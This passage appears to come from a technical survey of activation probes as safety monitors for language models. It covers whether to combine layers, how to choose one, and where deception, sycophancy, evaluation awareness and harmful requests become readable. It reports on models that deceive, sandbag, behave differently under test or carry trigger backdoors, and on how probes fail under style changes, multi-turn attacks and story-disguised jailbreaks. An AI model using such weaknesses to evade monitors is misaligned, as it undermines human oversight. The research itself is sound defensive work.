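With independent noise, a is centred on +1 for a harmful text and on −1 for a harmless one. The gap between a random harmful text and a random harmless one has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The harmful text scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the sum a + b, the gap has mean 4 and variance 4, which gives Φ(4/2) = 0.98. The sum contains all the information in a and b about the label, so no joint classifier can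 do better. Averaging the probes' scores also gives 0.98 if the developer averages them before the sigmoid, as the table assumes. Averaging probabilities would do slightly worse.

When the label requires both bits, every positive text has a = 1, but so does a third of the negatives, since the three negative combinations are equally common. A probe that reads only a ranks a positive above two thirds of the negatives and ties it with the rest. A tie counts half, so the probe's AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. Adding the scores of the two probes separates the classes perfectly, because a + b is 2 for every positive and at most 1 for every negative. Each probe outputs a probability of 0.5 when its bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, so their average is 0.5 for a positive and at most 0.25 for a negative, and the threshold has to fall between those two values.

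This is the shared-noise example used earlier to show what feature selection can lose, but with less noise. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses the term "suppressor variable" for an input like b. A probe trained on b alone learns a weight of zero, so averaging it with the probe on a leaves the ranking score at 0.92. A joint linear readout learns a − b, which equals s.

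If the label is "exactly one bit", each bit is independent of the label. A linear readout of both bits doesn't help. Give a the weight u and b the weight v. The two positive combinations score u and v, and the two negative ones score 0 and u + v. Comparing each positive with each negative gives four conditions for ranking the pair correctly:

u > 0, v > 0, v < 0, u < 0

With any nonzero weights, a linear classifier ranks exactly two of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5. If a weight is zero, ties give the same result. A nonlinear classifier can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 for the positives and 0 for the negatives.

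Only the shared noise and "exactly one bit" cases need a joint objective, and the second also needs a nonlinear classifier. In the other two cases, averaged probes do as well as anything else. Conditional probing alone doesn't show which cases need a joint objective. The next table shows how many bits of usable information *b* provides about the label, both alone and to a classifier that already has *a*.

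| Toy case | b alone | b given a, linear | b given a, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both bits | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared noise | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Exactly one bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For "both bits", the label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, because a quarter of the texts are positive. Learning b alone removes 0.31 bits. Once a is known, 0.50 bits remain, and learning b removes them all. So b removes more uncertainty when combined with a than by itself, yet separately trained probes still rank the texts perfectly. A positive conditional score shows that a layer adds information. To find out whether the layers need joint training, a developer has to compare a joint readout with averaged probes on the same layers.

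### How alike real layers are

Real layers are probably closest to the independent-noise case, but their noise is strongly correlated. If the errors in a and b have correlation r, the AUROC of the sum is Φ(2/√(1 + r)). This is 0.95 at r = 0.5 and 0.93 at r = 0.9, barely above the 0.92 of one layer. Even eighty layers with the same signal and an error correlation of 0.9 between every pair would reach only 0.93.

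The residual stream is one reason to expect high correlations between the errors of probes at different layers. Whatever misleads a probe at layer 20 is still there at layer 40 unless a later layer has cancelled it. For example, the word "emergency" in a question about a food delivery set off one of McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and it could mislead probes at many depths.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar layers are in sixteen language models, using 10,000 passages of web text. Their similarity score is near 1 if the passages that resemble one another at one layer also do so at another. They averaged it over all pairs of layers k apart to get ρ(k), and combined the results into a single number for a model with L layers:

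effective depth = L / (1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/L)·ρ(k)), summing over k from 1 to L − 1

This measure would equal L if all layers were unrelated and 1 if they were all alike. It fell between 1.15 and 2.30 for the models with at least seven billion parameters, which had 32 to 64 layers.

Much of this follows from the way each layer adds its update to the output of earlier layers. Gahtan and colleagues prove that if every layer's update were equally large and unrelated to all the others, effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 however deep the network. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20% to 44% below that value, mainly because their updates were correlated. Untrained copies with random weights had similar effective depths. A low effective depth therefore isn't evidence that a model wastes its layers, and Gahtan and colleagues warn against that interpretation. It also doesn't rule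 out a useful signal in one layer, since the similarity score gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and the signal a monitor needs may lie in a direction in which they vary little.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers each turned it by a similar small amount. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents, which the middle layers hardly changed.

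Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways a network could use depth. Successive layers might build more abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or act as an ensemble in which each layer makes its own noisy estimate of the same correction. In an ensemble of L layers, each layer contributes an error of order 1/L. If the errors are independent, their sum is of order 1/√L. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/L. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models of different sizes, and found that this part fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Small networks trained to imitate a deeper network with unrelated layers behaved similarly. They conclude that averaging is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the layers form a few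 groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group.

If the layers do form an ensemble, the residual stream already averages their signals. Suppose the activations after one layer are h_1 = s + n_1, and the next layer adds s + n_2, giving h_2 = 2s + n_1 + n_2. A probe on h_2 alone scores 0.98, the same as a joint readout of both layers. Averaging a probe on h_1 with one on h_2 counts the first layer's noise twice and lowers the score to 0.97. In the two cases with bits, if an early layer writes a into the stream and a later one writes b, both bits are present from then on unless something cancels them. A linear probe on the later layer can then detect "both bits", and a small nonlinear probe on it can detect "exactly one".

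Liu and colleagues found that consecutive updates point in largely unrelated directions, while Gahtan and colleagues found them strongly correlated. These findings may be compatible, because the similarity score Gahtan and colleagues used ignores rotation. Two updates can point in different directions for any one token and still score as similar if they group texts in the same way. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged over the tokens of each passage before comparing updates. If so, the same distinctions would recur in new directions, and a joint readout would have more weights to fit but little new information.

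Both results describe averages over ordinary text. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively? (2026)* tested models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. When fine-tuning was not constrained to preserve general language ability, the models used more layers to integrate information and reached plausible answers earlier on easier problems. Layers that look alike on web text may therefore differ more on difficult cases, where combining layers would help a monitor most.

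### Reading the difference between two layers

The same persistence that makes averaging unrewarding creates the conditions for subtraction. If a joint linear readout gives layers 20 and 40 equal and opposite weights, its score is

w·h_40 − w·h_20 = w·u

where u is everything that the layers between them add. Suppose that the intervening layers detect deception and write the result along w, where the topic of the text already causes large variation. A probe on layer 40 that uses w gets signal plus noise, and the same direction at layer 20 gives the noise by itself. This is the shared-noise case. The update may also be small next to the sum. In Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 64 layers, Gahtan and colleagues found that a layer's update was on average 18% as long as the activations.

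A probe on layer 40 can use thousands of directions other than w, however, and one of them may carry the signal without the topic. Subtraction helps only if no such direction exists or the training examples are too few to find it. One reason to expect some overlap is superposition, in which a network uses more features than a layer has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up others that overlap with it. An earlier layer could help remove interference that was already there, though a nonlinear probe on one layer might manage it too. In the extreme case of two features stored in a single dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a simple nonlinear one recovers both almost completely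 if they are rarely active. Subtraction also assumes that the signal is in one span of layers, but some features may form gradually across many.

Partly shared noise is more realistic than the perfectly cancelling noise in the table. *Explainable AI needs formalization* derives the best linear classifier when b contains only noise, which has correlation c with the noise in a. If the two noise variances are equal, the classifier's score is a − c·b and its AUROC is Φ(√2/√(1 − c²)). A correlation of 0.5 raises AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.95, but a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 0.999.

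Two layers that both predict the label can also share noise. Let a = s + n_1 and b = 0.5s + n_2, with a correlation of 0.9 between n_1 and n_2, as if a came from a later layer where the signal has grown. The best single layer scores 0.92. Averaging the two probes lowers this to 0.89, because the weaker probe adds nearly the same noise with half the signal. A joint readout scores 0.97 by computing about a − 0.73b, which gives b a negative weight even though b alone predicts harm.

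Measurements on real models so far are consistent with several of these patterns. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools (2026)* trained probes to predict whether an AI agent needs an external tool such as a search engine. In all six models, a probe on all layers scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher in AUROC than the better of two single-layer probes, one on the middle layer and one on the last. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 0.957 for all 41 layers, 0.920 for the middle layer and 0.929 for the last. Combining two layers that each scored 0.92 would have raised the score to 0.98 if their noise were independent, so either the layers' errors overlap heavily or the larger probe was overfitting. Some other single layer might also have matched the all-layer probe.

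*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models (2026)* found no advantage in probing all layers together. Its linear probes on all layers performed about as well as a linear probe on one layer, chosen in advance at 80% of the model's depth. When the probe was a small neural network, using the single layer worked better on both test sets, even though the network that read every layer could in principle have ignored the other layers.

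## Fitting a probe to one layer and choosing which

A fair test of whether extra layers help needs a good single-layer probe as its baseline. If the baseline is trained on poor data or reads a badly chosen layer, reading more layers will look more useful than it is.

### The standard recipe

Developers usually build a single-layer probe in five steps:

1. Collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, and label them.
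2. Run the texts through the frozen model and store the activations at each candidate layer.
3. Fit a regularised probe at each of these layers.
4. Choose a layer by cross-validation.
5. Set the alarm threshold on harmless traffic.

The main difficulty in trying many layers is storing the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, at two bytes per number, the activations of a 1,000-token text take up about 16 megabytes for one layer and 1.3 gigabytes for all 80. Averaging over the tokens before storing shrinks this a thousandfold, but makes it impossible to apply most other pooling rules later.

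Regularisation is necessary because the probe has so many weights. With 8,192 weights and a shift, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 8,193 texts, even if someone assigned the labels at random. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights to the loss:

average cross-entropy + λ(w_1² + w_2² + …)

A larger λ pushes the probe towards patterns that many examples share.

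In five-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the examples into five parts, trains a probe for each layer on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The developer then picks the layer with the best average score and refits the probe there on all the examples. Near-duplicates have to stay in the same part, or the probe can score well on test texts because it was trained on almost identical ones.

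For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that 1% of harmless texts exceed. With 1,000 harmless texts, only ten lie above it, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Putting ten texts above the threshold for a 0.05% target, the rate in Anthropic's live trial, takes about 20,000 harmless texts.

### Deception at layer 22, high stakes at layer 31

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried two sets of training data for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, explain that the contrasting instructions are system prompts telling the model to pretend to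 be either an honest or a deceptive person. The same factual statement, for example about the size of the blue whale, follows each prompt, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt came before it. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

The probe reads layer 22 of 80. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still consider this too weak for a robust defence, and note that the probe sometimes reacts to deception as a topic when nobody intends to deceive. The chat used to set the threshold had nothing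 to do with deception, so the false-alarm rate on honest conversations about fraud could be much higher than 1%.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts. GPT-4o generated pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and then wrote texts to fit them. The researchers discarded ambiguous texts and those whose label was too easy to guess from single words such as "minor". They chose layer 31 of 80 using five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic texts. That choice came from an earlier run; in the sweep they published, accuracy rises until layer 30 and then declines slowly.

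The curve is so flat that being off by one layer hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the sweep used mean pooling and synthetic texts, while the final probe used attention pooling and had to work on other data. The final probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six outside test sets. The same recipe, with a sweep of every fifth layer, gave 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe improved markedly after further training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would operate.

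### Google's probes skip the sweep

Kramár and colleagues used one fixed layer and searched over probe designs. Their probes read the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design from 100 random starting points. Using the median starting point for each design, the weighted test error was 0.064 for a linear probe with mean pooling and 0.025 for the best design. Picking the best starting point on validation data typically lowered the error by only another 0.003. They report no comparable figure for changing the layer, and they list probes on all layers as untested.

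The table compares three attention-based probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Test set | Attention probe, short training texts | Attention probe, long texts added | Selected probe, short training texts | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
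| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

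Adding long texts to the training data almost eliminated missed long attacks without changing the layer, but training took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe did nearly as well without long training texts because of its pooling rule. Neither the long texts nor the pooling rule solved the problem of detecting multi-turn attacks, which become malicious only over several messages, or attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The prompted model missed about half as many of both as the selected probe did, but it also flagged twice as many harmless security questions, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more readily. Another layer might have helped the probes, but it is equally plausible that they had too few examples to learn from, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

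### What a layer sweep can get wrong

The simplest mistake is to choose the layer on the test data and report that layer's score on the same data. Suppose the probes at all 80 layers have a true AUROC of 0.90, and a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative texts measures each with a standard error of about 0.02. The highest of 80 independent normal draws is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so if the errors were independent, the best layer would appear to score about 0.95. Layers share much of their error, which makes the inflation smaller. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so at r = 0.9 the best layer would appear to score about 0.915. Scoring the chosen layer on fresh texts removes the inflation.

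Small gaps between layers are also easy to overinterpret. In the same example, the difference between two layers has a standard error of 0.02 × √(2(1 − r)), or about 0.009 at r = 0.9, so a gap of less than 0.02 is weak evidence that one layer is better. Nonlinear probes add more noise because their scores also depend on the random starting point.

A sweep can hardly rank the layers when every score is close to 1. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on the four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions and instructions to answer honestly or falsely. The best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, in order of model size. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so tiny differences in score, rather than a change in the signal's location with scale, could have decided which layer came out best.

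Similar probe scores at every layer can indicate a problem with the data. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception in language models, trained a probe on lies about geography and tested it on lies about science. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A property that takes much computation to detect should be harder to read in the first layers, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template shared by the deceptive examples. Cross-validation can't catch this if every part of the data uses the same template.

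The best layer can also change with the data set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22 of a model, and McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the same model. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used layer 50 for an honesty task, the layer of the sparse autoencoder they also tested. These choices show how little agreement there is on a default layer, but not that the three tasks have different best layers, since the teams chose in different ways.

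If the best layer moves, a probe might fail on a new kind of deception only because it reads the wrong layer. Kumar tested this on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. He trained a probe at the best layer for one data set and tested it on another. He then retrained the probe at the best layer for the second data set, still using examples from the first. AUROC fell by 0.048 and 0.028, though it should have risen if the layer had been the problem, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. Kumar concludes that the two kinds of deception lie along different directions, which a better choice of layer doesn't fix.

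### How much the layer matters beside the training data

Natarajan and colleagues compared the two influences. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and varied the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the choice of tokens and the layer. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, differences between prompts alone would give a standard deviation of 0.084, and differences between layers alone would give 0.016.

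These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie between about half and three quarters of the model's depth. The layer's share would probably have been larger if they had included the first few layers. The result supports only the claim that a developer already working within a reasonable range of layers gains more from better training prompts than from adjusting the choice of layer.

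Natarajan and colleagues then fixed layer 20 and tested the probes on ten data sets of deceptive and honest responses. The prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and prompts written for specific types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised it to 0.797. Part of this gain comes from selection, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all the specialised probes on each data set and reported the best, much like choosing a layer on the test data. Selection is unlikely to explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697 on a set of lies told under pressure about well-known facts.

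The strongest evidence that layer 20 was not the bottleneck is a different comparison. When they trained a probe on part of each data set and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations at that layer contained enough to separate the honest and deceptive responses, but probes trained on other data did not find the right direction. (Some of these near-perfect probes may have used quirks of the data set, as the one in *Rift* may have done.)

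How well a probe handles changes of style also depends on its training data. Kumar's probe for the largest Gemma 3 model fell from near-perfect AUROC to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, when the model answered in styles such as pirate talk, slang or Shakespearean English. Adding four of the eight styles to the training data raised AUROC on the other four to 0.983. With the original data, the probe had relied on features that happened to correlate with deception in neutral prose.

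*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines several such features. It tests eight earlier linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a false answer appears in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will rate the true answer as the lie. A second test separates truth from how likely the model finds a statement, and a third separates it from the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and was also the best at detecting falsehoods when the model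 played characters such as a flat-earther.

A probe can even rank cases backwards on unfamiliar data. The non-profit research group EleutherAI (2026) reported that all five linear probes it tested in a lie-detection contest did this on at least one new data set. One of the contest's baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for a Qwen model on one validation set but 0.46 for a Gemma model on the other. EleutherAI's entry relied mainly on a separate language model as a judge. It used a linear probe only for transcripts in which an agent had used tools and the judge found no claims to check.

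Restricting a probe to selected directions in the activations may improve its transfer without new layers or new examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* splits activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and has a language model judge from examples which components reflect deception in general. Probing only those components closed 78% of the gap to an ideal selection on a test about insider trading, and 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. The directions an ordinary probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training set.

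Together these experiments make a good case that training data matter more than which single layer a probe reads. They don't show whether two layers would do better than one. Two layers that score the same when probed separately may still complement each other, as in the independent-noise example, or they may make the same errors, so that combining them adds nothing. A second layer might also help a probe separate deception from style or obedience, but a probe trained on both layers with the same narrow data could equally learn more shortcuts.

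### The case for one well-chosen layer

Choosing among 80 layers adds little risk of overfitting. Suppose a developer scores K finished probes on n validation texts that none of them trained on. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% probability the true accuracy of every probe lies within

√(ln(2K/0.05) / (2n))

of its measured accuracy. For 1,000 texts, this margin is 4.3 percentage points with one probe and 6.4 with 80. A joint readout of all 80 layers has to fit 655,000 weights instead of making one choice from a short list.

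This matters most when examples of the behaviour are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with one to ten positive examples, alongside 1,750 negatives for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonesty. For the five best probes, using all the negatives instead of a balanced sample raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. They had too few positives to set any aside for validation, so they fixed one layer per model in advance. They note that the best layer isn't known beforehand and leave a sweep for later work. A developer with so few positives can't reliably choose one layer, and learning weights for 80 layers would be even harder.

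Reading a single layer also saves resources, mainly because fewer activations have to be stored and moved, both during training and in a system that serves many users at once. The saving in computation is a weaker argument. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a separate classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B. Eighty such probes would still need only 1.3 million.

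Finally, a probe on one layer is easy to inspect. McKenzie and colleagues plotted the stakes score and the weight that their attention probe gave each word. In a request about a jammer that the probe wrongly scored as low-stakes, "jammer" had a high stakes score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes". From this, a developer can tell which examples to add. A probe on 80 layers would produce 80 sets of scores for each word, and a low score at one layer might be cancelling noise from another.

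Comparing a probe with a full language model gives a rough idea of how much a single layer might miss. On the high-stakes data, Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.929 when prompted to classify the conversations, barely above the 0.916 of a probe on one of its layers. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best language-model classifier caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe caught 43%.

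## Where in depth safety-relevant information becomes readable

A layer sweep produces a depth profile, which is a probe's score at each layer of a network. If each kind of harm were most readable at a different depth, a monitor that reads one layer would detect some kinds poorly, and that would be a reason to read several layers. If the profiles were broad and overlapped, one layer could be enough to detect them all.

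Researchers generally expect middle layers to work best. Skean and colleagues found that the best layer for text embeddings is often near the middle, and suggest that such layers have discarded low-level noise but not yet the information a task needs. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) offer another reason: middle layers represent abstract meaning, which the last layers turn into a prediction of the next token.

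Safety probes had an early success on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. According to Zolfaghari's *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes in 2024 to separate the deceptive states of such models from their normal ones, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes' training examples contained no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. But a behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be much easier to read than one that arises by itself.

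### Profiles by behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, where they applied the same procedure to deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. At each of the model's 32 layers, they averaged the activations over the relevant tokens and computed the probe's direction as the mean for texts with the behaviour minus the mean for texts without it. For deception they followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design of contrasting instructions, and for high stakes they used McKenzie and colleagues' training texts. Their sycophancy examples begin with a professor stating a belief, and a reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief.

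In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether factual statements were true, instructing them to answer honestly, to answer dishonestly, or neither. Their probes predicted whether the model would answer "True" or "False", which is not the same as detecting a lie. They also compared the features that a sparse autoencoder found under honest and dishonest instructions. For statements about cities, these features differed most around layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B.

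Two further studies looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) probed six models from four families. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) fitted a probe for harmful requests at every layer of a Llama-3-8B model. The table gives the best layer from each study, except for *SafeDepth*, where it gives the layer whose score the paper singles out.

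| Behaviour | Model | Position read | Best layer | Relative depth | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed true-or-false answer | Llama-3.1-8B | last token before the answer | about 14 of 32 | 44% | accuracy peaks here | Long and colleagues |
| Instructed true-or-false answer | Gemma-2-9B | last token before the answer | about 21 of 42 | 50% | accuracy peaks here | Long and colleagues |
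| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | mean over the answer | 12 of 32 | 38% | AUROC 1.000 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | mean over the reply | 19 of 32 | 59% | AUROC 0.940 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | mean over the user's message | 20 of 32 | 63% | AUROC 0.949 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Evaluation awareness | Llama-3.3-70B | mean over the prompt | 24 of 80 | 30% | AUROC 0.829 | Nguyen and colleagues |
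| Evaluation awareness | Nemotron3-49B | last token of the prompt | first layers | near 0% | AUROC about 0.8 | Heidari and colleagues |
| Harmful request | Llama-3-8B | last token of the prompt | 16 of 32 | 50% | AUROC 0.946 | Li and Harris |
| Unsafe agent run | Qwen3-4B | last token or mean | 22 of 36 | 61% | macro-F1 0.809 | Jiao and Anderson |

Deception becomes readable earliest in Bajwa and Poesio's comparison. They suggest that more complex distinctions become readable at later layers: the deception probe has to detect one contrast in the instructions, while the sycophancy probe has to combine the reply's stance with the truth of the user's claim. But the peaks are less distinct than they look in the table, because the deception score was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. A probe at layer 19 or 20 would have scored almost as well on deception as one at the best layer, and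 it would have been at or next to the best layer for the other two behaviours.

The same behaviour can also peak at different depths in different models. High stakes peaked at 63% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, but McKenzie and colleagues, using the same kind of training texts, chose a layer at 39% of the depth of Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio wonder whether larger models identify high stakes earlier. Deception probes don't follow that pattern. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read Llama-3.3-70B at 28% of its depth. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) chose layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (73%) and layer 20 of 36 in the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B (56%), after a sweep that also varied the instructions. Since the teams used different probes and selection rules, these figures can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

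The depth at which a probe can detect sycophancy depends heavily on what the probe has to distinguish it from. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and disagreement in Llama-3.3-70B. Classifiers confused the two kinds of agreement in layers 5 to 20 but separated them almost perfectly in layers 65 to 80. They identified disagreement about equally well throughout. A developer who trains a probe to distinguish sycophantic agreement from disagreement could therefore choose an early layer, get a high score, and end up with a probe that detects agreement in general. Bajwa and Poesio made this less likely by including genuine agreements as 29% of their negative examples, though they didn't check how well their probes separated these from the sycophantic ones.

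Two other papers on sycophancy reach different conclusions about how concentrated the signal is. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that probes on Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 did best in the middle layers, and that a few attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention step, held most of the signal. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested eleven layers of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the signal is spread evenly over the middle and late layers. At each layer, the average activation rose or fell steadily from rejecting to sycophantic replies in 30% to 36% of dimensions. This is weak evidence if the trend covers only the three levels that the probe separated (rejecting, neutral and sycophantic), because three random numbers are in rising or falling order a third of the time.

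Different kinds of harm may also become readable at different depths. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, examined which sparse autoencoder features harmful requests activate in Llama-3.1-8B. Features at layer 3 mostly matched single words and local meanings, such as lying. Those at layer 7 matched concrete scenarios such as bomb-making, those at layer 11 matched harmful intent such as fraud or hiding evidence, and those at layer 15 covered broader categories such as abuse and conspiracy theories. These are representative features, not classifier scores, so they don't show how much worse a fraud detector would perform at layer 15 than at layer 11.

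In the safety results, middle layers beat the last one, as expected, but only slightly. Jiao and Anderson's probe for unsafe agent runs scored 0.809 at layer 22 and 0.790 at the last layer. In *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), which introduced SIREN, probes for harmful text peaked in the middle layers at an F1 of about 79%, within four points of guard models, which are fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe.

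### How the token and the probe move the peak

A depth profile describes one position in the text, and another position can give a different profile. The clearest case is Nemotron3-49B, where Heidari and colleagues took a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair was addressed to "a real user" and the other to "an AI evaluator". They tested the direction on real conversations and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the last token, AUROC was about 0.8 in the first layers and close to chance in all later ones. When they averaged the score over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the MASK questions from the conversations. The information was therefore still present at other positions, although a developer who saw only the last-token profile would conclude that it disappears early.

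Their profiles also mix how readable the information is at each layer with how well the direction transfers, because they didn't fit the direction to the kind of prompt they tested it on. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the direction ranked prompts backwards. An AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7 to anyone who knows to reverse the ranking. A low point may mean that the direction transfers badly at that layer, even though a probe trained on prompts similar to the test prompts would do well there.

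When a property develops as the model writes its response, probes at the end of the prompt can miss it at every layer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. At the last token of the prompt, probes predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy. Accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher at the end of the passage where the reasoning turned sycophantic.

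The best way to combine tokens also varies. On conversations unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe averaged activations over all tokens and had an AUROC of 0.774. The better of their two last-token probes had 0.687. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word. Bajwa and Poesio chose all the layers using averaged activations, so a last-token probe might have done best at a different layer.

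Harder inputs can shift the peak for the same model and position. When Long and colleagues moved from simple statements to ones joined by "and" or "or" and to open-domain claims, the peak in Llama-3.1-8B moved from layer 14 to layer 16. In Gemma-2-9B, a standard linear probe gave a jagged curve, while one designed to separate a statement's truth from the presence of negation levelled off at layer 21.

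One apparent effect of depth comes from comparing probes trained on different examples. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B on six sets of examples and reported each set's best layer. They write that evaluation awareness is clearest around layers 23 and 24, and support this with an AUROC of only 0.642 at layer 71. But 0.642 is the highest score that one of the sets achieved at any layer, so it shows that the set was poor and isn't evidence about late layers in general.

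### Vocabulary and other shortcuts

The first few layers have done little computation, so a property that is already readable there probably depends closely on the wording. Zolfaghari's experiment shows that an early peak can be misleading. She made two copies of each of five models, fine-tuning one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and trained probes to tell from the activations which copy had processed a text. In four of the models, AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers. When she reworded the questions, AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five.

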